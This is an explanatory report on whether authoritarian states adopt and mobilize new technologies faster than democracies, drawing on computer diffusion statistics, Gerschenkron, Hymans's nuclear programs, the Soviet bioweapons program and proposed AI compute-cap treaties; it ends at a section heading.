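# Do authoritarian states adopt and mobilize new technologies faster than democracies?

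## What counts as being faster with a new technology?

Economists, historians and political scientists have long disagreed about whether authoritarian states adopt new technologies faster than democracies. Unlike in a democracy, voters in an authoritarian state cannot remove their rulers through competitive elections. Some predict that a state able to command its industry will bring a new technology into use sooner, because it can direct money, engineers and factories without waiting for firms to see a profit. Others predict that decentralized market economies will spread a general-purpose technology (one that many sectors can use, such as electricity or computing) faster, because many firms try it at once and copy what works.

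The dispute now also matters for AI policy. Several groups have drafted treaties that would limit the computing power states may use to develop AI. The value of such a treaty depends partly on how quickly a government that decided to break it could obtain the banned system.

The command view is about governments that direct industry, and the market view is about economies that run on prices, so neither prediction is strictly about authoritarian states. Dictators have ruled market economies, and elected governments have rationed steel in wartime. The two camps also mean different things by "faster", since bringing a technology into use is different from spreading it through an economy.

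### Four kinds of speed

Invention is making something work for the first time. Adoption is the first use of a technology by a country, a firm or a person. Diffusion is how widely the technology spreads among those who could use it and how heavily they use it. Mobilization is quickly moving people, money and equipment to one goal set by the state. Its most concentrated form is the crash program, a state project to reach one defined technical goal as fast as possible.

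The early computer shows how much these can differ. According to the University of Manchester's *A Summary of Tom Kilburn's Achievements*, engineers at Manchester ran the first working electronic stored-program computer in June 1948, and the first production machine of the type, a Ferranti Mark 1, followed in February 1951. A stored-program computer holds its instructions in memory, so a user can give it a new task without rewiring it. Britain also has a strong claim to the first computer for office work, LEO I, which the catering firm J. Lyons built to run its own business. ETHW's *LEO I and Early Computer Development* places it ahead of the 650, which IBM announced in 1953. Britain was therefore at least level with the United States in invention and early adoption.

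By 1966 Britain trailed badly in the diffusion of computers. The Ministry of Technology's estimates in Hansard (1967), the parliamentary record, put the number installed per million people at 37 in Britain, 48 in West Germany, 63 in Switzerland and 144 in the United States. The ministry warned that countries may have defined "computer" differently. The smaller gaps may therefore mean little, but the definitions would have to differ a great deal to explain the nearly fourfold gap between Britain and the United States.

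Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in how long they take to adopt new technologies but widened in how intensively they use them. They attribute a significant part of the nineteenth century's divergence in incomes to adoption delays, and the twentieth century's to intensity of use. If they are right, a country can adopt new technologies promptly and still fall behind in income because it uses them less.

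Mobilization is different again, because the state chooses which sectors to expand. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* reports that American aircraft output in 1944 was about 28 times its 1939 level, while clothing output was 5 percent below it. A large mobilization can also begin slowly. The federal government created its first mobilization agency in August 1939 and did not finish setting up such agencies until May 1943, according to *Industrial Mobilization*.

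### Measuring adoption and diffusion

The simplest measure is the date a country first uses a technology. A single machine in one laboratory is enough to set that date, so it measures adoption but not diffusion. Economists often convert it into an adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country.

Counts of units per head come closer to measuring diffusion, but speed can then mean either proportional growth or absolute increase. Between 1965 and 1966, Britain went from 26 computers per million people to 37, a rise of 42 percent. The United States went from 104 to 144, a rise of 38 percent. Britain's proportional growth was faster, but the United States added 40 computers per million people that year, more than the 37 per million that Britain had in total. Countries that start with few units tend to look fast in percentage terms, which is a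 reason for caution about growth rates in any economy that is catching up.

Unit counts can also mislead in command economies, because a ministry can order factories to install machines, which raises the count whether or not anyone uses them well.

A third measure, taken from surveys, is the share of firms that use a technology. It counts a firm where one clerk occasionally tries the technology the same as a firm that has rebuilt its production around it. It also counts large and small firms equally. If a country has 1,000 firms and only the ten largest use a technology, but those ten employ half of all workers, then 1 percent of firms use it and half of the workforce works for a firm that does. Both figures are correct, but comparing one country's share of firms with another's share of workers would be misleading.

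### Regime type and economic system

Regime type is a state's position between autocracy and democracy, which cross-country studies often express as a Polity score. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Polity IV Project* describes a 21-point scale that runs from -10, a hereditary monarchy, to +10, a consolidated democracy. Coders rate a country's democratic and autocratic features separately, then subtract the autocracy rating from the democracy rating. Our World in Data (2026) lists the conventional cut-offs: -10 to -6 for autocracies, -5 to 5 for mixed regimes ("anocracies") and 6 to 10 for democracies. The data open to researchers stop in 2018, and the project's US government funding ended in February 2020, according to a notice from the Center for Systemic Peace. Research on how generative AI spreads therefore needs another source of regime ratings.

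A Polity score doesn't measure who owns the factories or who decides what they make. In a command economy, the state decides what firms make, buy and invest in, while in a market economy, firms make those decisions themselves, based on prices.

In *The System Paradigm Revisited* (2016), the Hungarian economist János Kornai drew this distinction by crossing three forms of government (democracy, autocracy and dictatorship) with two economic systems, capitalism and socialism. He argued that capitalism can exist under all three governments, but that socialism, by which he meant state ownership and bureaucratic coordination enforced by a communist party, can exist only under autocracy or dictatorship. Autocracies and dictatorships are both authoritarian states in the sense given above, but Kornai separated them because an autocracy tolerates a legal, if weak, opposition and rules without mass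 terror.

Kornai listed fast technical progress among the usual traits of capitalism and slow progress among those of socialism. Outside the arms industry, he counted only one revolutionary innovation from the socialist countries. Ernő Rubik invented his cube in socialist Hungary but could not interest the country's industrial managers in it, and capitalist firms abroad spread it around the world. Kornai considered the economic system one cause of technical progress, alongside a country's income, its schools and its state support for research.

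The table below uses the looser pair of market and command, which turns on who decides and leaves ownership aside.

| | Market economy | Command economy |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | United States today (regime disputed) | United States in 1943 (economy disputed) |
| Authoritarian state | Singapore (regime disputed at the margin); China since 1978 (economy disputed) | Soviet Union |

The Soviet Union is the clear case because it had one legal party, state ownership and, from the late 1920s, central planning. Singapore's economy runs largely on prices and private firms, although the state holds large stakes in companies. The People's Action Party has won every general election there since 1959 against legal opposition parties, which fits Kornai's description of autocracy. Someone who believes the opposition could take office if enough voters wanted it would put Singapore one row higher.

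The Center for Systemic Peace no longer counts the United States as a democracy. It scored the country +5 in 2020, just below the threshold for democracy, +8 in 2021, and 0 from January 20, 2025. For that last date, the Center rates the president's authority as unlimited and political competition as restricted, but it still records competitive elections. This report defines democracy by whether voters can remove their rulers, so it keeps the United States in the democratic row. A researcher who relied on the Center's latest scores would class it as a mixed regime.

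The United States in 1943 may be a case that Kornai's table rules out, though historians dispute how much the government really commanded the economy. That year the War Production Board, the federal agency in charge of war output, put into effect the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminum. Agencies such as the War Department and the Navy submitted their requirements, and the Board compared these with expected supply and fixed an allotment for each agency. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed numbered allotments, in effect ration tickets, down to subcontractors and then to the mills. Cheating carried a fine of $10,000, a year in prison or both.

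Most historians have credited the plan with nearly doubling munitions output, from about $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree in *The Paradox of Planning* (1996). The plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when the country was already beginning to cut munitions production. It also covered three materials, while the previous scheme had covered a long list, so they see it as a retreat from detailed planning. They attribute the slow start to the time it takes to build plants, and argue that much of the coordination happened through the market. Whichever account is right, the episode does not contradict Kornai, because most firms stayed in private hands and his definition of socialism requires state ownership.

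China since 1978 is the hardest case to place. The regime has remained authoritarian while the economy has changed. Townships replaced the people's communes in 1983, the government gradually freed farm prices, and private property entered the constitution in 2004, as Mihályi and Szelényi recount in *Kornai on the affinity of systems* (2020). In 2016 Kornai judged China a capitalist dictatorship, though he noted that others saw it as still in slow transition or as a hybrid, half socialist and half capitalist. Mihályi and Szelényi, who follow a later change of mind by Kornai, hold that China resembled an authoritarian capitalist state until 2013 and has since been turning back under Xi Jinping, with growing interference in markets and private property. Official statistics are little help, because their categories blur the line between public and private firms. The market column seems right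 for most of the period but doubtful for the years since 2013. Throughout, the state has also used industrial policy, steering favored industries with subsidies, targets, procurement and protection.

### Why China against the United States is not a test

If China put a technology to use faster than the United States, regime type could be one reason, but so could differences in income, schooling, state support for research, population, the mix of industries and the weight of state-owned firms. A comparison of only two countries cannot separate these causes, even with statistical adjustment.

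A country behind the frontier can also borrow from the one ahead, so it could move quickly for reasons unrelated to its form of government. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a model of two rival AI powers, one six months behind the other, in which the follower at first draws 81 percent of its progress from the leader. That figure follows from the scenario's assumptions and is not a measurement of China.

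The Soviet Union and the United States differed in both regime type and economic system, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. A better way to isolate regime type is to compare authoritarian market economies such as Singapore with democratic ones. To isolate the economic system, researchers can compare command and market economies among authoritarian states, or compare China before and after 1978, when the economy changed but the same party stayed in power. If Kornai is right, nobody can observe a lasting command economy under an elected government, so evidence on the effect of command without authoritarian rule has to come from short wartime episodes, whose interpretation is disputed. All these comparisons leave other differences in place, so economists turn to data on many countries over many years and control for income and education.

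### Compute caps and breakout time

Compute is the processing capacity for training and running AI systems, and analysts usually count it in advanced chips. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that anyone may use to develop AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Andrea Miotti helped to draft, proposed such a limit worldwide and took some of its principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

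In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. To make the limits enforceable, the draft would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

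A fixed cap on computation becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a run at the legal limit would match the capability of one that needed about 240 times as much computation when the treaty began. The draft treaty therefore restricts some AI research as well as chips.

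In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to do so. American officials defended the 2015 agreement with Iran partly on the ground that it lengthened this time from two or three months to about a year, long enough for other governments to notice and respond. For AI, breakout time is the time from a state's decision to break a compute cap to its possession of the forbidden AI system. Unlike the nuclear measure, which leaves out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon, the AI measure covers the whole process up to the finished system, including gathering chips, securing power and training.

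Scher and colleagues concede that their draft may leave breakout time too short because it lets existing chips keep running. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might extend breakout time to a decade or more. They accept the shorter time to keep today's AI in use, and rely on inspection and enforcement to compensate.

Speed should be measured from a government's decision, which may come well before any public breach. Many treaties allow a member to withdraw after a notice period, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how long that period should be for an AI agreement. Four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements examined in an earlier study. A government that had already decided to withdraw could spend those months preparing. The other members have only the time left after they detect a breach and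 organize a response, and in Gan's model that time shrinks as the stock of chips grows.

A breakout is an act of mobilization, which favors the command view. But a government can mobilize only the chips, engineers and power stations that it has or can quickly get, and the supply of these depends heavily on how widely computing had already spread through the economy.

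## When does central command speed up a technology program?

The argument for central command is that a state may be better than a market at four things: concentrating scarce resources on one goal, overriding the people who lose from it, planning past the next election and guaranteeing a buyer for the result. Only some of these abilities have much to do with authoritarian rule.

Concentrating a scarce resource helps most when money can't quickly produce more of it. Suppose a country has 200 engineers who understand a new process, and forty firms employ five each. Five may be too few to make the process work. A ministry can put all 200 in one laboratory. A market might eventually do the same, since the firm with the best prospects can outbid the others, but only if some firm expects to profit from the process. Under the ministry's approach, the engineers have to drop their other work, and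 the ministry may have picked the wrong process.

New technologies also create opponents. A railway takes farmers' land, and a new process can ruin the owners of old plants. In a democracy these people can sue, lobby and vote, and they sometimes delay a project for years. An authoritarian government can ignore many of them, but not all, since some may be generals or ministers whose support the ruler needs.

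Power stations and engineering schools take many years to produce benefits, and the claim about elections is that an elected government may cancel what its predecessor began. A ruler who expects to stay in power for twenty years can wait for those benefits. This assumes that he does stay, doesn't lose interest and doesn't dismiss the minister in charge.

A guaranteed buyer can speed up a technology program when firms don't want to build factories for a product that has no customers yet and customers don't want to plan around a product that nobody makes. Any government with a budget can promise to buy, as the United States did for Covid-19 vaccines under Operation Warp Speed.

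Concentrating resources and guaranteeing purchases therefore require a capable state with money to spend, whether democratic or authoritarian. If authoritarian states have an advantage of their own, it should be that they can more easily override people who lose out from a new technology and plan for the long term.

### Gerschenkron's late industrializers

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the classic version of this argument. Fishlow (2003) traces it to a 1951 conference essay that later gave its title to Gerschenkron's book *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). Marx had written that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. Gerschenkron thought this was only half true. A country that industrializes late may grow at a different speed and build different institutions because it starts from behind.

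Gerschenkron began with the prerequisites for industrialization that Britain had in the eighteenth century and later industrializers lacked. *Economic Backwardness* (St John, 2024) lists capital, a wage labor force and entrepreneurial initiative among them. Latecomers had to find substitutes. The state could raise investment funds that private savers did not supply, and a few large plants full of machinery could make up for the shortage of experienced firms and workers. *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization* (Good, 1973) quotes his proposal that the more backward a country was, the more it relied on special institutions to supply capital and guidance to new industries, and the more coercive those institutions were.

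A latecomer's great advantage is that the technology already exists. Its government can visit railways and steel mills abroad instead of guessing whether they will work, which removes much of the risk of picking the wrong process.

Tsarist Russia was Gerschenkron's main example of the state as a substitute. Industrial output there grew by 8 to 9 percent a year between 1890 and 1900, faster than in Germany or Japan. It is harder to say whether the state caused this growth, since Russia might have grown just as fast without the state's help. Suesse and Grigoriadis (2025) test this in *Financing Late Industrialization*, using records of individual factories.

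Sergei Witte, Russia's finance minister from 1892 to 1903, changed the State Bank's rules so that it could lend heavily to private industry. Earlier governments had put the bank's branches in provincial capitals to collect taxes and deposits, so a factory's distance from a branch was unrelated to Witte's policy. In 1890, before the policy, that distance did not predict how well a factory did. By 1908, factories nearer to a branch had grown faster in revenue, use of machinery and output per worker. The effect was larger where commercial banks were few and markets small, as Gerschenkron's theory implies.

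This is good evidence that state credit can speed up industrialization in a poor country, but the policy was milder than command. The factories stayed private, and although the center often decided how much each branch could lend, local managers chose the borrowers and tended to favor people they knew. Suesse and Grigoriadis also decline to call the policy good for Russia overall, since they could not measure what other uses of the money might have achieved, and the costs fell largely on poor taxpayers.

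The episode fits the claim that authoritarian governments can override losers, but not the claim that they keep to long-term plans. Witte pressed on against the rural poor who paid for the loans and the landed nobility who feared losing their power. But the tsar dismissed him in 1903 in a quarrel over expansion into Korea, and the war with Japan that followed strained the budget. Witte's successors dismantled the lending program after about a decade, although no election had threatened it.

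### Distance to the frontier

If command helps a country copy what others have invented, the advantage of command should shrink as the country runs out of things to copy. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) models this idea, defining the technology frontier as the productivity of the most advanced economy.

Write *a* for a country's productivity as a share of the frontier, so that *a* = 1 for a country that has caught up. As Zilibotti sets it out in *Growing and Slowing Down Like China* (2017), the share changes from one period to the next according to

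*a*(next period) = (η + γ × *a*) / (1 + *g*)

where *g* is the growth rate of the frontier, η measures how much a country gains by imitating and γ how much it gains by innovating. Every country can copy from the same frontier, so the gain from imitation doesn't depend on *a*. Innovation builds on what a country already knows, so γ counts for little when *a* is small and for a lot when *a* is near 1.

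An economy can't have the highest η and the highest γ together, because lenders are wary of newcomers. Young entrepreneurs have no savings and can borrow little, so they run small projects. Established ones can finance large projects from past profits, and new machinery brings in foreign technology, which raises η. But innovation depends on talent, and nobody can tell whether entrepreneurs are talented until they have run a firm for a while. An economy that keeps all its established entrepreneurs, good and bad, invests heavily and imitates well, which Zilibotti calls investment-led growth. Under innovation-led growth, the economy replaces the weaker entrepreneurs with newcomers, so it invests less but innovates more.

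In a hypothetical example, the frontier stands still (*g* = 0), the investment-led economy has η = 0.2 and γ = 0.7, and the innovation-led economy has η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. A country that starts at 20 percent of the frontier reaches 34 percent in the next period with investment-led growth and 28 percent with innovation-led growth. A country that starts at 60 percent reaches 62 percent with investment-led growth and 64 percent with innovation-led growth. The two do equally well at 50 percent, which is the gap in η (0.1) divided by the gap in γ (0.2). A country that stays investment-led stops catching up at two-thirds of the frontier, but one that switches to innovation-led growth eventually catches up completely.

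A poor economy may switch to innovation too soon without government intervention. Subsidies for investment and limits on competition can then speed up its growth by helping established firms expand. The same policies do harm later by keeping weak firms alive, and politics makes them hard to remove. In the model in the earlier working-paper version by Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2002), firms that profit from protection can bribe politicians to keep it.

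The data support the later part of this story better than the earlier part. Zilibotti compared 47 emerging economies between 1965 and 2014, sorting them by the number of procedures required to register a new firm. Where barriers were high, a rise of ten percentage points in output per worker relative to the United States went with average growth about 2.4 points lower. Where they were low, the same rise went with growth only about 1.2 points lower. High-barrier countries may also have grown faster while they were far behind, as the model predicts, but the original paper's estimate of this difference is imprecise. Zilibotti treats all these results as correlations. His measure of barriers goes back only to 2004, so he had to apply it to earlier decades.

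Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti's model concerns governments that protect and subsidize established firms, which elected governments also do. It includes neither dictatorship nor central planning. In his account of China, Zilibotti distinguishes such support for firms from central planning. He argues that China grew somewhat under socialist planning before 1979, but far below its potential, and that rapid growth came after market reforms. The model therefore supports industrial policy in countries that are far behind, but gives little support for a full command economy at any stage.

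A country can also be too far behind to catch up by copying. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) describe how a country far enough behind may stay poor or fall further back if it becomes much worse at absorbing foreign technology, for instance because it lacks educated workers. A government's order to copy a foreign machine won't work if its engineers can't understand the machine.

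A country's average distance from the frontier can also be a poor guide to its position in a particular technology. China's income per head was 27 percent of the American level in 2016, according to Zilibotti, yet some of its industries were already among the best in the world. The model's implications for such a country depend on the industry, and a planner who succeeds by copying in one industry may have to guess in another.

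### China as an "engineering state"

Dan Wang, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, makes the best-known current case for central command. In an essay for The Freedom Frequency, he calls the United States a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state". America's lawyers protect inventions and fortunes, which encourages people to start companies. China's state can concentrate resources on enormous building projects and makes sure data centers get the electricity they need. High-speed rail is the example most visitors notice.

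Over the past year, Wang has stopped believing that the engineering state is better placed to win at AI in the long run. Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls and partly because Beijing wants them to buy Chinese ones. Their leaders also know what happened to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, after the government cracked down on the country's technology entrepreneurs in 2020. The Chinese economy is also weak, with high unemployment and low consumer spending.

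Two of these reasons are problems with central command itself. The government can direct its laboratories toward worse chips, and its power to override anyone in the way can frighten people out of taking risks. American export controls, by contrast, would hurt an elected government just as much. Wang still calls China's strengths formidable, but he now finds its weaknesses daunting too. His essay is an informed opinion about a contest still under way, and weapons programs from the last century provide a firmer test.

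### The race to a first nuclear test

Building an atomic bomb should be the kind of project that central command does best. It has a definite goal, needs thousands of specialists and has a single customer, and no government leaves it to the market. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), counts the years from a government's decision to pursue the bomb to its first successful test. The table below gives his dates for the first five countries, along with the outside help each one had.

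| Country | Regime type | Decision | First test | Years | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democracy | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British research and refugee scientists from Europe; no proof that a bomb would work |
| Soviet Union | Authoritarian | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Spies inside the American project; knew that a bomb worked |
| Britain | Democracy | 1946 | 1952 | 6 | Its scientists had worked on the American project, but the United States ended cooperation in 1946 |
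| France | Democracy | 1954 | 1960 | 6 | Little direct aid; a few scientists had wartime experience in Canada |
| China | Authoritarian | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training, equipment and technical data until 1960 |

Authoritarian states were not faster as a group. The three democracies took three, six and six years, and the two authoritarian states took four and nine. Five countries are too few for the averages to show much, especially as China was much poorer than the others, and the United States had a huge industrial economy and was fighting a world war.

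The Soviet Union provides the strongest case for central command. It had lost more than 20 million people in the war, yet it tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved one or two years. Knowing that a bomb would work also saved time, since Soviet scientists did not have to persuade Stalin that the project might succeed. Counting from 1943, when Stalin's government set up a laboratory for the bomb, the program took six years, the same as Britain's and France's.

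The British and French bomb projects fit poorly with the claim about elections. In Britain, a Labour government began the project and a Conservative one, elected in 1951, carried out the test. France's project survived several changes of government and a new constitution between 1954 and 1960. Both projects lasted partly because voters had little say. Attlee made the British decision with a handful of ministers, and Parliament heard of it only in 1948. Elected governments can protect a project from politics if they keep it secret and both main parties want it, though this may be harder when a project takes people's land or jobs.

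### Why personal rule slowed the bomb

The time taken to develop nuclear weapons varies much more among authoritarian states than between authoritarian states and democracies. The Soviet Union took four years. North Korea started in 1980 and, by Hymans's count, had its first successful test in 2009. Iraq and Libya never succeeded in building a weapon.

Hymans set out to explain why nuclear weapons projects became slower and less successful after 1970, a trend that surprised most experts. He counts 17 states that seriously pursued the bomb. The seven that started before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years on average. North Korea's 29 years pull up that figure, but the other two averaged about eleven. If technology were the main obstacle, projects should have become faster as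 nuclear secrets leaked and equipment came onto the black market.

Hymans rejects several other explanations for the delays. Most of the later projects began in countries that had already run a research reactor for years, so inexperience does not explain them. Nor does a lack of money, because the states that failed had been richer per head, on average, than those that succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty discouraged many countries from trying, but its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, and the slowdown had begun by then. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012), though, that export controls and inspections had made some difference in recent years.

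Hymans's explanation is about management. Scientists and engineers have to solve thousands of small problems, and they do it best when they control their own work and can report bad news. In what he calls legal-rational states, strong institutions stop leaders from meddling in technical decisions. In neopatrimonial states, where a "big man" rules through personal loyalty, no such institutions restrain him, and officials expect him to interfere. Hymans adds in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2013 essay, that the more such a leader wants the bomb, the more likely he is to interfere. The case for central command rests on the opposite intuition, that a ruler's determination speeds a program up.

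Iraq is his clearest example. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein ordered Iraq's scientists to build a weapon, and they responded with enthusiasm. His government spent about a billion dollars on the program over the next decade. But the leadership distrusted the scientists and set them against each other, and the program became dependent on unreliable foreign suppliers. By 1991 it had produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. After invading Kuwait, the regime launched a crash program to make a single bomb within months from reactor fuel supplied by France and the Soviet Union, but this effort also made almost no progress.

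Hymans argues that China's bomb project succeeded under Mao, as personal a ruler as any, because it was spared his usual methods. Its head, General Nie Rongzhen, put expertise ahead of political reliability when choosing people and described himself as a servant of the experts. The first test came three years ahead of the original target. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent top scientists to work on farms and badly delayed China's nuclear submarine. In Hymans's view, China might have had no bomb for another decade if Nie had been merely competent.

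The Soviet project fits the theory less well. Hymans includes it among the successes that depended on scientists' autonomy, and historians of the project broadly agree. But Stalin was a personal dictator, and he put Lavrenty Beria, the former head of his secret police, in charge. If a project can run well under them, state institutions matter less than whether rulers choose to leave the scientists alone. That makes the theory harder to use for prediction, because outsiders can see what kind of state a country has more easily than how it treats its physicists.

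Selection also skews the later group of states. West Germany and Japan could probably have built a bomb quickly but chose not to, so the group consists of weaker states and its average speed is lower. Hymans's comparison still shows that authoritarian control doesn't guarantee speed, but it doesn't show that nuclear projects everywhere have become slower.

### Secrecy and the Soviet biological weapons program

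In the 1970s the Soviet Union began a large new biological weapons program and hid much of it behind a civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat. The state had just signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, so it had to conceal the whole effort from foreign governments and many of its own citizens. The program ran into trouble despite central command, ample funding and a determined leadership.

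Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that much of what a laboratory needs is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and can't fully write down. Bacteria vary, lose their potency and die in storage, and technicians learn to handle them by working beside someone who already can. How well that knowledge spreads depends on how managers organize the work and whether the staff trust each other. According to a roundtable on the book at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, she thinks the Soviet program suffered from rigid central planning, supply shortages, political interference and secrecy.

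Secrecy hampers a program by dividing the work into compartments. If one institute grows an organism and another prepares it for use, and neither may know what the other is doing, a problem that one has solved can hold up the other for years. Staff can't ask a colleague for help without revealing why they need it. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programs are hampered more than open ones for this reason, and that small programs, such as those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, ran into the same kinds of obstacles as large ones.

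Democracies also compartmentalize secret programs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted his scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the scientific staff at Los Alamos, which was closed to the outside world, discuss the whole problem at weekly meetings. A program hidden among supposedly civilian institutes across a country can't easily copy this arrangement.

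The Soviet state also interfered in biology. In 1948 it suppressed genetics in favor of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, who denied that genes existed, and the field recovered only after the mid-1960s. Stalin left physics largely alone in the same years. A false theory of physics would have produced a bomb that visibly failed. Mistakes in biology caused no such obvious failure, and the state took much longer to notice them.

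### China's whole-nation system

Chinese officials call the crash-program method *juguo tizhi*, or the "whole-nation system". The central leadership picks a goal and gives one commission power over every ministry, province and research institute that can contribute. The project then gets priority for the best people and equipment.

They trace the method to "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the collective name for China's early strategic weapons and space projects. The Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. In 1962 the leadership set up a special commission under the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, which could order ministries to supply what the bomb project lacked. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and it launched a satellite in April 1970. It took 32 months to get from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen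 bomb, compared with more than seven years for the United States.

Those later dates complicate Hymans's story a little. China tested its hydrogen bomb and launched its satellite after the Cultural Revolution had begun, so the turmoil did not stop every such project, perhaps because Zhou protected some of them. Both successes also came after other countries had achieved the same things. Three countries had already tested hydrogen bombs by 1967, so China knew it could be done.

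The term became common later, mostly to describe how the state trained Olympic athletes. Xi Jinping's government now speaks of a "new whole-nation system" for technology, including advanced chips. The bomb project is a mixed precedent for that work. A government can easily copy the commission's power to commandeer supplies, but that does not automatically bring Nie's willingness to put expertise above loyalty, which was unusual in Mao's China.

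### The Manhattan Project as command under a democracy

The Manhattan Project, the fastest nuclear project in the table, was run by a democracy, but it was as much a command project as the others. Its director, Leslie Groves, had the highest priority rating for scarce materials. Private companies such as DuPont built and ran the plants, but the government paid for everything and was the only customer. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. The project cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

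Defenders of the authoritarian advantage can answer that democracies use central command only in emergencies, as when American car plants turned to making aircraft, while an authoritarian state can use it at any time. This is partly true. Britain and France did build nuclear bombs in peacetime, but the Cold War gave them a strong motive and neither had to ask much of its citizens. Authoritarian states have demanded more of their people. The Soviet Union used prisoners to help build the plants that made plutonium for its bomb, and China kept its project going while millions of people starved.

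An authoritarian government may therefore be able to start crash programs more often than a democracy and impose heavier burdens on its people, but the history of nuclear programs does not show that it finishes them sooner.

### Conditions that favor command

While China was working on the atomic bomb, it also mobilized villagers to make steel. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the Communist Party told villagers across the country to produce it in small backyard furnaces. Much of the metal was useless, and the campaign took people away from the harvest, which made the famine worse. The same party ran both efforts under the same leader, so regime type can't explain why the bomb program succeeded and the steel campaign failed.

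Central command depends on a reliable way to check whether orders have been carried out. Nobody could fake success in the bomb program, because the bomb would either explode or not. The steel campaign had a target in tons, which local officials could meet by melting down cooking pots and reporting the result as steel.

The bomb also had a single buyer, China's armed forces, which could specify the weight and yield they needed. Steel has many buyers, such as makers of rails, tools and bridges, who need different grades and can tell quickly when they have the wrong one. A planner would have to collect all their complaints to do as well as a market, but in 1958 officials had good reason not to pass complaints upward.

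The number of users matters for a related reason. A few hundred trained people can look after a nuclear weapon, but when millions of people must learn a technology, adapt it and build it into their work, they have to make decisions that a ministry can't make for them.

A known path helped the Soviet Union and China a great deal, but it matters less than the other conditions. The United States had none in 1942, so Groves funded several methods of producing bomb material at once. A state can handle this kind of uncertainty by funding several approaches if it is rich enough and the goal is clear enough. The distance-to-frontier model probably underestimates command in such cases, though most inventions at the frontier don't have so clear a goal.

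A technology can also outgrow these conditions. The first electronic computers served a few military and scientific users who knew exactly which calculations they needed. By 1966, according to the British figures, the United States had about 28,000 computers in banks, airlines, insurance offices and factories, and no ministry could have written a single specification to cover all their uses.

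## Why might decentralized market economies spread technology faster?

The case for markets starts from the premise that no ministry can write a specification for every user, so users have to choose for themselves. Economists have given three reasons why a technology may then spread faster: users know things that planners don't, competition punishes firms that fall behind, and some rulers have reason to fear a new technology. The first two reasons concern how a country's economy runs, and only the third concerns how it is governed.

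### Users know where a technology pays

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument about knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Many economists of his time treated planning as a calculation of how best to use existing resources to meet people's wants. Hayek objected that nobody has all the information the calculation requires. Much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", for example that a machine stands idle on Thursdays or that a customer would accept a rougher finish at a lower price. Such facts change daily, and the people who know them may not realize that they matter to anyone else.

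Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has disappeared. The price rises, and users everywhere economize on tin without needing to know which happened.

Hayek's argument is about planning in general, but it matters most for a technology with many uses. Suppose a planner has 1,000 electric motors and 5,000 workshops want one. The planner can ask each workshop how much it would gain, but every workshop has a reason to exaggerate. If the workshops have to pay, those that expect little benefit drop out, and so do some that would benefit a great deal but can't borrow the money.

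Users also have to work out what to do with the motor. In The New Bazaar's podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes how factories first adopted electricity. Owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, and they gained little. The large gains came when they powered each machine separately and rebuilt the factory layout. A ministry could have ordered every factory to scrap its steam engine, but it would have struggled to order the new layouts because the best one differed from factory to factory.

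Local knowledge matters less when a technology works only if everyone adopts the same version, as with railway gauges. Thousands of separate choices can then produce incompatible systems, and a government that picks one standard may save years.

### Firms that cannot fail

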